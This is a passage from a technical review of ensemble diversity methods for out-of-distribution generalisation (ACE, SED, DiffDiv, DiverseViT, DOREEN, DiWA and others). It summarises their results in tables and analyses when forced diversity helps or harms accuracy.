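Daniels and colleagues describe two fundamental limits. ACE is sensitive to the bound, and its heads, like D-BAT's models, can disagree because of something unrelated to either rule. A better estimate of the bound wouldn't fix the second problem. With ACE, the irrelevant feature needs to appear in only as many target inputs as the bound requires. If a fifth of the target photographs had a date stamp and no training photograph did, both heads could classify by the background, with one reversing its answer on stamped photographs. At a bound of 0.2, this would bring the disagreement loss close to zero.

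Irrelevant features could also distort the estimate of the bound, because the validation loss would stay low past the true mix rate as long as the heads disagreed on those features. Daniels and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that makes the network's representations of training and target data more alike, but they did not test it.

The people who proposed ACE produced all of these results, and some of them have a commercial interest in it. The company Aligned AI and a grant from the US National Institute on Aging helped fund the work, and a patent on the method is pending. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, described the idea earlier on the company's website. It starts with an apocryphal story about a vision system meant to find tanks in forests. The photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without, so the system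 could succeed by recognising the weather.

One of ACE's inventors has since played down this kind of test. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) writes that ACE separated darkness from the presence of a tank, but that a well-trained image model could probably do the same after seeing enough tanks and forests. The test photographs would no longer be OOD for such a model. The objection applies to most of the image datasets used here, since birds, faces and vehicles are all common in large models' training data. It is weaker for measurement tampering, where ordinary training data may not contain the relevant exceptions.

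Other work from 2026 uses selective disagreement or unlabelled target data for different purposes. The heads in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* disagree only on blurred images, but the method gives those images no pseudo-labels and keeps the extractor frozen.

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* studies networks that adapt to new data by becoming more confident in their own predictions. Five runs on blurred photographs produced networks with almost equal confidence but accuracies from 32.9% to 45.1%. The paper proposes adapting several copies at once, with a diversity term that penalises them for being alike, and averaging their predictions. When a vision transformer adapted to corrupted photographs one at a time, accuracy averaged 60.6% with a single copy, 62.2% with several copies and no diversity term,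 and 63.4% with the best diversity term, so more than half the gain came from using several copies.

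## Diversifying without data from the new distribution

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE compare models' predictions on unlabelled images from outside the training distribution, because accurate models all agree on the training set. Since suitable images are often hard to collect, researchers have also tried to get useful diversity from the training set alone.

### Disagreeing on hard training images

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, make models disagree on the training images that the ensemble classifies worst. Their method, SED, adds D-BAT's agreement loss to ordinary training and weights it separately for each image. If $\ell_n$ is the loss of the ensemble's combined prediction on image $n$, and $B$ is the current batch, the weight is

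$$\alpha_n=\frac{\ell_n}{\left(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\ell_b\right)^2}.$$

If a batch of four photographs has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, the mean is 0.5 and the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 6.8, so the disagreement term acts mainly on the fourth photograph. Early in training, when every loss might be about 2, each weight is only 0.5. The average weight in a batch is one divided by the mean loss, so the term becomes stronger as the models improve.

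This should work well when the hard images are exceptions to a spurious rule. In the original Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background misclassifies waterbirds on land, so those images receive large weights. But if every cow stands on grass, the animal rule and the background rule both fit every image. Any hard images are hard for some other reason, such as blur, so disagreement about them may not separate the two rules.

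SED also reduces the computation needed to compare models. Five models form 10 pairs and 50 form 1,225, so SED compares one random pair per batch. It also trains only the last two layers of a pretrained vision transformer. With five models, an epoch took 53 seconds, but it took 585 when Rubinstein and colleagues compared every pair. An epoch with 50 models took 2,189 seconds, although they describe the computation needed for training as constant in the number of models.

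### Accuracy on ImageNet

Rubinstein and colleagues trained on the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, a far larger dataset than earlier diversity methods had used. They tested on ImageNet-A (photographs that ordinary networks tend to misclassify), ImageNet-R (drawings, paintings and other renditions) and ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs). They also retrained only the last two layers of the ordinary ensembles, using either different seeds or different hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). DivDis and D-BAT used unlabelled ImageNet-R images. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the combined predictions.

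| Ensemble | Models | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C, mildest | ImageNet-C, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 85.4 | 37.9 | 44.7 | 75.6 | 38.5 |
| Different seeds | 5 | 85.4 | 39.9 | 46.3 | 75.7 | 38.6 |
| Different hyperparameters | 5 | 85.4 | 39.9 | 46.5 | 76.0 | 39.0 |
| DivDis | 5 | 85.1 | 36.3 | 41.8 | 77.2 | 40.2 |
| D-BAT | 5 | 85.1 | 37.8 | 45.2 | 77.2 | 40.3 |
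| SED | 5 | 85.3 | 43.0 | 48.7 | 77.3 | 40.7 |
| Different hyperparameters | 50 | 85.5 | 42.5 | 48.5 | 76.0 | 39.0 |
| SED | 50 | 83.6 | 50.6 | 53.8 | 75.8 | 39.3 |

With five models, SED beats the ordinary ensembles by about 3 points on ImageNet-A and 2 on ImageNet-R, and roughly matches 50 models with different hyperparameters. Fifty SED models do much better on both datasets, but lose almost 2 points on ordinary photographs. DivDis scores below a single model on ImageNet-R, even though it trained on unlabelled images from that dataset.

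The individual SED models are no better than the alternatives. The best of the five, chosen by oracle selection, scored 38.3% on ImageNet-A and 45.3% on ImageNet-R, almost the same as the best of five models with different hyperparameters. The ensemble's gain therefore comes from combining models whose errors are less alike. Averaging the five SED models' weights instead of their predictions gave a smaller gain, reaching 40.3% on ImageNet-A and 46.1% on ImageNet-R. Weight averaging didn't help the ordinary ensembles on either dataset.

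The disagreement term probably did not cause these gains. When Rubinstein and colleagues applied it more thoroughly, by comparing all ten pairs of models in every batch, accuracy fell to 37.6% on ImageNet-A and 44.9% on ImageNet-R, about the same as a single model. They also noticed that random pairing sometimes made the models diverse without the disagreement term. This could only happen if the choice of pair also determined which models learned from each batch. The models would then be training on different samples of the data, which is an old way of making an ensemble diverse. The most important baseline is therefore random pairing without the disagreement term.

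A test with a weaker network also gives little evidence that SED is more accurate than an ordinary ensemble. With a frozen ResNet-18, both scored 20.8% on ImageNet-R, and they differed by at most 0.1 points on the other OOD sets.

The original Waterbirds dataset gives better evidence that disagreement helps, because SED did not use random pairing there. Worst-group accuracy for an ensemble of four was 80.6% with SED, 78.3% with both DivDis and D-BAT, and 72.0% with ERM. DivDis had the best single model, at 87.2% compared with 83.5% for SED. Unlike DivDis and D-BAT, SED did not use unlabelled validation images, although the training set does contain labelled exceptions.

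### Detecting unfamiliar images

Disagreement between models is more clearly useful for detecting OOD inputs. The usual approach averages the models' probabilities for each class and treats an input as unfamiliar if the highest average is low. This doesn't distinguish models that are each uncertain from models that contradict each other. The average probability for "cow" is 0.5 if two models both give it 0.5, but also if one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1.

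Rubinstein and colleagues propose the Predictive Diversity Score, which takes the highest probability that any model gives to each class and adds these up:

$$\mathrm{PDS}(x)=\sum_{c}\max_m p_m^{(c)}(x).$$

They also divide by the number of classes, which doesn't affect the ranking of inputs. Without this division, the score is $0.5+0.5=1$ for the two undecided models and $0.9+0.9=1.8$ for the two that contradict each other. When every model is certain, the undivided score is the number of different answers they give.

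The next table gives the AUC of five-model ensembles for telling ordinary ImageNet photographs from OOD ones. The iNaturalist and OpenImages photographs show classes that are not in ImageNet.

| Ensemble | Score | ImageNet-C, mildest | ImageNet-C, most severe | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | Average probability | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Different seeds | PDS | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
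| Different hyperparameters | Average probability | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| D-BAT | PDS | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| SED | Average probability | 0.641 | 0.845 | 0.960 | 0.915 |
| SED | PDS | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

The new score is nearly useless for models that differ only in their seeds, because such models rarely disagree. On OpenImages, five of them gave an average of 1.23 different answers per photograph, while five SED models gave 4.11. SED with the new score does best in every column, but it leads models with varied hyperparameters and the usual score by only 0.01 to 0.04. For photographs of new classes, D-BAT does about as well as SED.

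Unlike SED's accuracy gains, its detection gains held up when all pairs were compared. The AUC rose slightly on corrupted photographs and fell by less than 0.01 on new classes. Detection also depends on which images are treated as hard. When Rubinstein and colleagues fixed the hard images in advance, using 18,002 photographs on which a pretrained model had low confidence, accuracy hardly changed, but the AUC fell from 0.941 to 0.911 on OpenImages and from 0.896 to 0.845 on severely corrupted photographs.

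However, an ensemble that detects OOD images well can still classify badly. Rubinstein and colleagues chose separate SED ensembles for the two kinds of shift, according to how well each detected the OOD test images. The one for new classes was 82.9% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the one for corrupted photographs was only 1.0% accurate. Its five models gave five different answers to practically every photograph, and only the strength of their disagreement distinguished familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones. Classifying the photographs would therefore require a second model.

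### Generating the missing combinations

Another approach is to generate the images on which models should disagree. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) introduces DiffDiv, which does this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones. The diffusion model is trained on the same correlated images as the classifiers. If trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand, it might still produce a cow on sand, and two classifiers could then disagree about that image.

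The experiments used three datasets in which several features all predicted every training label:

- coloured shapes that varied in colour, orientation, scale and shape
- UTKFace portraits that varied in ethnicity, gender and age
- CelebA portraits that varied in skin tone and face shape

The diffusion model produces fewer new combinations the longer it trains. To measure this for the coloured shapes, Scimeca and colleagues labelled the generated images with a separate classifier, trained on data that included every combination of features. Early in training, many images showed new combinations but looked little like the real data. In a middle stage, which they call originative, the images looked more realistic and some combinations were still new. Later, the model reproduced the training data almost perfectly, and new combinations became rare.

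The useful stage came at about 10 to 100 epochs for the coloured shapes, 450 to 800 for UTKFace and 1,000 to 1,200 for CelebA. A classifier trained on every combination would not be available in practice, so Scimeca and colleagues suggest looking for the stage at which the generated images make an ensemble much more diverse with little loss of validation accuracy. This needs no OOD labels, but it requires training an ensemble for each stage considered.

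They then trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18s with 3,000 generated images and compared them with ensembles that used real images with uncorrelated features. They tried five diversity terms, including the mutual information from DivDis. The table shows how many of the 100 models stopped relying mainly on the easiest feature, with the models' average ID accuracy in brackets. Each result is for the diversity term that made the most models stop relying mainly on that feature.

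| Dataset (easiest feature) | No diversity term | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes (colour) | 0 (100.0%) | 16 (72.9%) | 11 (78.6%) |
| UTKFace (ethnicity) | 0 (92.0%) | 38 (84.7%) | 23 (81.6%) |
| CelebA (pale skin) | 0 (85.7%) | 14 (72.4%) | 9 (65.0%) |

Generated images led about two thirds as many models to learn a different feature as real images did. Scimeca and colleagues describe the two as comparable, partly because the measured diversity of the ensembles' predictions was almost always within 5% of the level with real images. Models can evidently disagree about as much without learning a different feature as often. One possible reason is that models can disagree by recognising the unlabelled images, as they can with D-BAT, and generated images may contain flaws that make them recognisable.

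Even the smaller numbers may be too high. Scimeca and colleagues counted a model as relying on whichever feature gave its highest test accuracy, however low that accuracy was. The CelebA task has two classes, so an average ID accuracy of 65% suggests that some models had learned little. The choice of diversity term also matters a lot. With generated images, the mutual-information term moved 6 models on the coloured shapes, 2 on UTKFace and none on CelebA.

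The DiffDiv experiments also used some real OOD data. Scimeca and colleagues chose the weight of each diversity term using real images with uncorrelated features, so someone without such images would have to set the weight another way.

### Attention heads in one transformer

DiverseViT also trains without extra images. In this method, Nicolicioiu and colleagues applied the gradient-alignment penalty inside one vision transformer. The transformer's attention heads, which combine information from different patches of an image, are parts of one classifier, whereas DivDis and ACE use separate classifier heads.

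The network adds up the contributions of all its attention heads, so an ordinary input gradient doesn't show what each one uses. Nicolicioiu and colleagues therefore compute the gradient of the top class score through one attention head at a time. If $c_{n,i,j}$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of attention heads $i$ and $j$ at patch $n$, the penalty for an image with $N$ patches is

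$$\frac1N\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{n=1}^{N}c_{n,i,j}^2.$$

Separate models can satisfy the penalty by using alternate pixels of the same object. Nicolicioiu and colleagues hoped that the structure of a transformer would stop its attention heads from doing the same.

After training, they prune the network by setting the output of unwanted attention heads to zero and scaling up the rest, with no retraining. In the experiments, they kept only the best head. The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent on the digit-and-vehicle images, where the vehicle is the intended feature and each digit is paired with the same vehicle in 90% of training examples.

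| Training | All attention heads | Best attention head only |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.9 | 64.4 |
| With the penalty | 62.3 | 70.1 |

Pruning helps more than the penalty on the digit-and-vehicle images, as it did on Waterbirds, and it works even on a transformer trained without the penalty. On the digit-and-vehicle images, the gain from using both is the sum of their separate gains. On Waterbirds, the penalty adds only 0.5 points by itself but 2.3 points after pruning. The larger gain after pruning makes sense if the penalty separates the bird from the background without changing how much the full network relies on each. With the penalty, most attention heads in the digit-and-vehicle network could predict either the digit or the vehicle but not both, while after ordinary training more heads could predict both.

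Nicolicioiu and colleagues describe the pruned scores as an upper bound because they used labelled OOD images to pick the best attention head. They also used OOD validation accuracy to choose the training settings, so even the unpruned scores depend on labels from the shifted distribution.

### Rich features

A model can only use the intended feature if its feature extractor has learned it, so rich feature learning splits training into two phases. The first trains the extractor to capture as many useful features as possible, including spurious ones. The second trains a simple classifier on those features with a method meant to select the reliable ones, such as V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between training environments.

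The approach began with *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022), which introduced the Bonsai algorithm. Bonsai trains networks in several rounds, each of which discourages reuse of earlier features, and then trains one network to represent all the features found. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2023) proposed FeAT, which trains on the examples that earlier rounds got wrong while preserving the features that worked on the rest.

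Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, argue that these methods beat ERM mainly because their features are more diverse. They measure diversity with the Vendi score. For $n$ features, it uses a matrix $K$ of the similarities between every pair, with ones on the diagonal. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

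The diversity score is 1 if all $n$ features are identical and $n$ if they are all unrelated, so it acts as a count of distinct features. On coloured digits, features from Bonsai and FeAT scored higher than those from ERM and also gave better OOD accuracy. During ERM training, diversity and OOD accuracy both rose briefly, then declined.

The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from coloured digits and is mostly correlational. Diversity alone can't explain good features, because the diversity score was almost at its maximum before training, when the features were random. Leng and colleagues allow for this by counting only informative features. A feature is informative if a classifier using only that feature has a training loss of at most $\delta$. One extractor is richer than another if it has all of the other's informative features and at least one more. An extractor that captures both animal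 and background is richer than one that captures either alone, but the definition doesn't rank the animal above the background.

They then prove that FeAT cannot learn anything beyond what ERM learns if ERM's training loss is small enough. FeAT looks for new features in examples that ERM gets wrong, and there are none when a spurious feature perfectly predicts the training labels. SED's search for hard images has a similar weakness.

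Their own method, DOREEN, trains two or more networks at once, penalises similarity between features both within and across the networks, and joins all the features for the second phase. A second result gives the condition under which training another network this way adds a new feature. Suppose the first network has a training loss of $\lambda$ and no other feature would lower it. A second network does better to learn a missing informative feature than to copy an existing one if the penalty for copying exceeds $\delta-\lambda$, the most that learning the new feature instead could add to its training loss.

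The proof covers a penalty that counts only exact duplicates, so a slightly altered copy would not be penalised. The proof also assumes that training finds the best solution, which is doubtful given the simplicity bias. In practice, DOREEN uses the determinant of a similarity matrix. For two features with similarity $s$, this is $1-s^2$, which is 0 for identical features and 1 for unrelated ones. The published loss adds the determinant to a quantity that training minimises. This would reward duplicates, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

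Leng and colleagues tested the features on three versions of the coloured digits, using V-REx for the second phase. The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent.

| First phase | Colour predicts the label better | Shape predicts the label better | Extreme spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0 | 81.2 | 49.0 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 65.4 | 82.5 | 51.5 |
| Gradient-alignment penalty | 65.3 | 84.0 | 51.9 |
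| FeAT | 70.8 | 84.7 | 49.7 |
| Diversity within one network | 68.8 | 85.1 | 55.3 |
| DOREEN | 69.6 | 85.6 | 56.7 |

FeAT slightly outperforms ERM on the first version but not on the third, as the theory predicts. DOREEN clearly beats the ordinary ensemble, so its gain doesn't come just from having more networks. But an earlier penalty that diversifies features within one network comes within 1.4 points of DOREEN on every version, so making the networks differ from one another adds little.

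Rich features help little without a good second phase. When Leng and colleagues used ERM for that phase as well, DOREEN's accuracy on the first version was 17.7%, compared with 69.6% with V-REx.

They also tested DOREEN on three real datasets: Camelyon17, satellite images of land use, and wildlife-camera photographs. They tried three methods for the second phase on each dataset, and DOREEN had the highest average score in all nine comparisons. Its lead over the next-best features was 0.3 to 1.7 points, often less than the variation between runs. They did not include the ordinary ensemble in these comparisons, so some of the gain may come from using more than one extractor.

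The second-phase method made a much larger difference on Camelyon17. With V-REx, ERM features gave 71.6% and DOREEN features 78.0%. With deep feature reweighting, which refits the classifier on labelled OOD images, ERM features gave 95.1% and DOREEN features 96.9%. Ordinary training had already produced most of the features the classifier needed, and the labels helped far more than the extra diversity did.

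### What replaces the target data

The four methods differ in what they use to separate competing rules, and in how much outside information their experiments required.

| Method | What it uses to make models or features differ | OOD or environment data in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| SED | Training images with a high ensemble loss | OOD test images, to choose the detectors |
| DiffDiv | New combinations from a diffusion model | Real images with uncorrelated features, to set the diversity weight |
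| DiverseViT | Gradients of attention heads on training images | Labelled OOD images, for pruning and settings |
| DOREEN | Similarity between features on training images | Several training environments or labelled OOD images, for the second phase |

Only DiffDiv is designed to supply the feature combinations that are missing from the training data when a spurious correlation is complete. It depends on diffusion models' tendency to recombine features, and nothing in the training data guarantees that they will recombine the right ones.

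## Diversity in models that are averaged

Choosing one model from a diverse collection requires labels from the new distribution or some other outside information. Averaging the models requires neither, but it lets bad models affect the result. For squared error, an exact identity gives the amount by which differences between the models reduce the error of their average.

### The ambiguity decomposition

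Let models $f_1,\dots,f_M$ predict a number $y$, and let $\bar f$ be the average of their predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994 that

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-y)^2-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their predictions, which Krogh and Vedelsby called the ambiguity. This follows from writing each member's error as $f_i-y=(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$, squaring both sides and averaging over the members. The cross term is $2(\bar f-y)$ times the average of $f_i-\bar f$, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same proof for weighted averages.

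Suppose the right answer is 10 and two models predict 12 and 14. The table shows two ways of pushing them apart.

| Predictions | Average | Mean member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 14 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 8 and 14 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 12 and 18 | 15 | 34 | 9 | 25 |

Both changes raise the spread by 8. The first leaves the members' average error unchanged, so the ensemble's error falls by 8. The second raises the members' average error by 24, so the ensemble's error rises by 16. Forced diversity therefore helps only if it increases the spread by more than it increases the members' average error. A regulariser that rewards only spread gives both changes the same reward.

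The identity compares the ensemble with its average member, not its best one. If "cow" is 1 and "camel" is 0, the animal rule predicts 1 for a cow in the desert and the background rule predicts 0. Their average has a squared error of 0.25, half the members' mean squared error, but the animal rule alone has no error.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, derive similar formulas for other losses, each with its own way of combining predictions. For cross-entropy, the combined prediction is a normalised geometric mean. Accuracy has no such formula, and diversity can lower accuracy. If three models are each right on 40% of inputs in a two-class task, their majority vote is right 40% of the time when they make the same mistakes, but only 35.2% of the time when their mistakes are independent. Wood and colleagues conclude that diversity should be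 traded off against bias and variance rather than maximised.

### Averaging weights from independent runs

Models trained separately differ somewhat even without a diversity term in the loss, which would compete with accuracy. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach in a method called DiWA, which averages the networks' weights instead of their predictions. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

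When the weights are close together, the averaged network behaves much like an ensemble. For squared error, its expected error on the target distribution is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b^2+\frac{v}{M}+\left(1-\frac1M\right)c\right]+O(\Delta^2).$$

The bias $b$ is the gap between the label and the average prediction over all possible training runs. The variance $v$ measures how much the prediction varies from run to run, and the covariance $c$ measures how much two runs' predictions vary together. The last term, locality, grows with the distance between the members' weights and their average.

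If a single network has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, its expected error is 5. Ignoring locality, averaging 20 such networks reduces the error to 4.05 if their covariance is 3, and to 2.15 if it is 1. Making the training runs more varied lowers the covariance, but averaging more runs does not reduce the bias.

Ramé and colleagues relate the bias to correlation shift, in which the relationship between inputs and labels changes, and to kinds of target input that training did not cover. They relate the variance to diversity shift, in which the inputs themselves change. Their proof of the link to variance assumes very wide networks and training examples that barely resemble one another. Weight averaging failed, as the theory predicts, on coloured digits whose colours were linked to different labels at test time. Averaging does not remove a shortcut that every run has learned, such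 as recognising cows by the grass.

DiWA fine-tunes the same pretrained network many times, varying the learning rate, the order of the examples, the random changes to images and other settings. The runs must start from the same weights and use fairly similar settings, or the averaged network can be worse than the individual networks.

The main test was DomainBed, the benchmark Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used to compare methods. Each of its five datasets has several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and researchers hold out one domain at a time for testing. Ramé and colleagues chose settings using held-out images from the training domains. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 whose final layer they trained before fine-tuning the whole network.

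| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, best of 20 runs on validation data | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| Weights averaged along one run | 87.8 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 46.6 | 67.1 |
| Predictions of 20 runs averaged | 88.1 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 67.2 |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
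| DiWA, 60 runs | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 68.0 |

The previous best method, SWAD, averages weights along one run and scored 66.9%. Most of DiWA's gain over ERM comes from averaging itself, since averaging along a single run already adds 1.5 points. Using 20 separate runs adds another 0.5 points, or only 0.2 when the final layer starts from random weights. The datasets also suit DiWA because diversity shift dominates in them.

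Still, the benefit seems to come from diversity. On Office-Home, networks that shared fewer mistakes gained more from averaging. Mixing networks trained with three different objectives raised accuracy on the dataset's artworks from 67.7% to 69.1%, with 60 networks in both cases.

### Many different spurious features

Averaging can correct errors even when all the models rely on spurious features, provided those features differ. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) give an example with dogs, cows and camels in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. In the training data, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and fur.

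Now both models classify a picture of a brown dog on grass. The first gives scores of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. The second gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but the averages are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the ensemble answers "dog". The animal's shape raises the score for "dog" in both models, while the two spurious features raise the scores for different wrong answers.

Averaging the predictions of two models that are both wrong can give the right answer only if the task has at least three classes. In a two-class task, both models favour the same wrong class, so their average does too. Averaging therefore can't correct such errors on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, which each have two classes.

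Lin and colleagues also analysed a three-class problem in which each of two models uses two reliable features and three spurious ones, with none in common. After the shift, each spurious feature breaks with probability $p$ and then points to a random class. They give the accuracy of one model as $1-p^3/9$ and that of the ensemble as

$$1-\frac{2p^5}{81}-\frac{17p^6}{729}.$$

At $p=0.9$, the formulas give 91.9% for a single model and 97.3% for the ensemble. The single-model formula appears to miscount ties. Treating ties the same way as in the ensemble formula changes the single-model result to $1-5p^3/27$, or 86.5%, which makes the advantage of averaging larger than the published one.

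One experiment added 32 coloured patches to images of handwritten digits, and in training every patch predicted the digit. Two networks trained from different starting weights scored 71.1% and 71.8% at $p=0.7$, and their ensemble scored 78.6%. At $p=0.9$ the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6% and the ensemble 29.3%, so averaging still helped but left most answers wrong. With only one spurious colour, both networks learned it and averaging helped little. Different starting weights can evidently supply useful diversity when there are many shortcuts of similar simplicity, but not when one shortcut stands out.

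Lin and colleagues first noticed such corrections in WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of the image model CLIP before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Over five shifted versions of ImageNet, mean accuracy was 58.1% for the original model, 53.8% for the fine-tuned model and 63.0% for the averaged model. WiSE-FT uses no diversity regulariser, so the original and fine-tuned models differ only because they learned from different data.

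An overconfident model can make the average worse because its predictions outweigh the others'. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model was 37% accurate, but its average confidence was over 70%. Fine-tuning with softened labels and blended images, which reduces overconfidence, raised the averaged model's score to 64.9%. Part of this gain could come from a better fine-tuned model, but scaling down the ordinary fine-tuned weights before averaging worked nearly as well.

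### When forced diversity does harm

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested directly whether a diversity term improves an averaged classifier. They trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, with three or four networks in each, and tried four measures of diversity. One of the four training objectives can be written as

$$\bar\ell+\gamma\,(\bar\ell-\ell_{\mathrm{ens}}),$$

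where $\bar\ell$ is the members' average loss and $\ell_{\mathrm{ens}}$ is the loss of their averaged prediction. For squared error, the difference in brackets is exactly the ambiguity. A negative $\gamma$ encourages diversity, a positive one discourages it, and $\gamma=0$ is ordinary training.

Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, encouraging diversity lowered the accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18s from 71.5% to 71.1% at $\gamma=-0.5$ and to 70.2% at $\gamma=-0.9$. When diversity was discouraged, 74% of 149 large-network ensembles did as well as before or better, but 56% of the small-network ensembles did worse.

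Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to the many confident, correct predictions that large networks make. Suppose two models both give the right class a probability of 1. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the models can differ only if at least one gets worse. If one drops to 0.8, their mean squared error rises to 0.02, but their spread rises to only 0.01. If the models instead predicted unbounded numbers, one could move to 1.2 and the other to 0.8, and their average would still be right.

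Their measurements support this. The regulariser increased disagreement mostly on test images that an ordinary ensemble had classified correctly. Ensembles of large networks that predicted numbers instead of classes could benefit from the regulariser, and it harmed classifiers less when they were trained to be less confident.

The results were similar on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, but that is a mild shift. None of these experiments had a complete spurious correlation, and the regularisers acted on training images, where disagreement means at least one model is moving away from a known label. DivDis and D-BAT apply their regularisers to other images, so the study doesn't show that they would do the same harm. The gradient penalty's ensemble on PACS and the fully paired version of SED on ImageNet do fit the study's pattern, since neither clearly beat a single model.

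Diversity can harm an ensemble even when it doesn't make any member worse. Abe and colleagues built more than a thousand ensembles from networks they had not trained to differ. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, mixing architectures helped slightly. But the best ensembles combined the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. This held on corrupted ImageNet photographs too.

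Two studies extend the pattern beyond classifiers. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) found that more diverse predictions were not enough to improve ensembles of diffusion models, and that ensembling helped less, and sometimes hurt, as the individual models got stronger. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) penalised language models for having similar internal representations or similar predictions. Neither penalty gave a lower OOD loss than an ordinary ensemble. The penalty on representations did help in an image experiment, where Yunis trained a linear classifier on the networks' features.

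### Models that share parameters

Separately trained networks already differ to some extent. Networks that share weights are cheaper but tend to be more alike, which leaves a diversity term more to add. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, compared three kinds of five-member ensemble on CIFAR-10. The members of a deep ensemble share nothing, and those of a TreeNet share their lower layers. The members of a BatchEnsemble share almost everything. Member $i$ has weights

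$$W_i=W\circ(r_i s_i^\top),$$

where all members use the same matrix $W$, $r_i$ and $s_i$ are two short vectors belonging to that member, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries.

Their regulariser, Sample Diversity, feeds the members images of random noise and pushes their output vectors towards being at right angles to each other. The table shows results on the most heavily corrupted test images. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

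| Ensemble | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Sample Diversity | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, Sample Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 54.3% | 57.9% | 0.170 | 0.134 |
| TreeNet | 52.3% | 54.5% | 0.234 | 0.213 |
| BatchEnsemble | 51.2% | 54.5% | 0.285 | 0.175 |

Mehrtens and colleagues conclude that diversity terms help more when members share more parameters. Their accuracy figures don't show this, since the deep ensemble gained most, but their calibration figures support it better, since BatchEnsemble improved far more than the others. On uncorrupted images, another regulariser, ADP, cut BatchEnsemble's calibration error from 0.097 to 0.032 but raised the deep ensemble's from 0.023 to 0.032.

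Sample Diversity lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.3 points, probably because it does not interfere with predictions on the training data. When ImageNet photographs replaced the noise, the TreeNet's score on corrupted images fell to 52.0%, slightly below its score with ordinary training. Mehrtens and colleagues suspect that a constant supply of new noise images is more useful than a limited set of photographs.

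Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, show that BatchEnsemble has little diversity without a diversity regulariser. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images it scored 54.7%, compared with 55.8% for a single network and 57.5% for a deep ensemble. On a measure of disagreement between members, it scored 0.008 and the deep ensemble scored 0.176. On handwritten digits its members gave nearly identical answers and had nearly identical weights. Zamyatin and colleagues used a fairly small network and short training, and they note that BatchEnsemble's inventors reported better results with larger networks. They did not test a diversity regulariser, but their results suggest that one would have plenty of room to increase BatchEnsemble's diversity.

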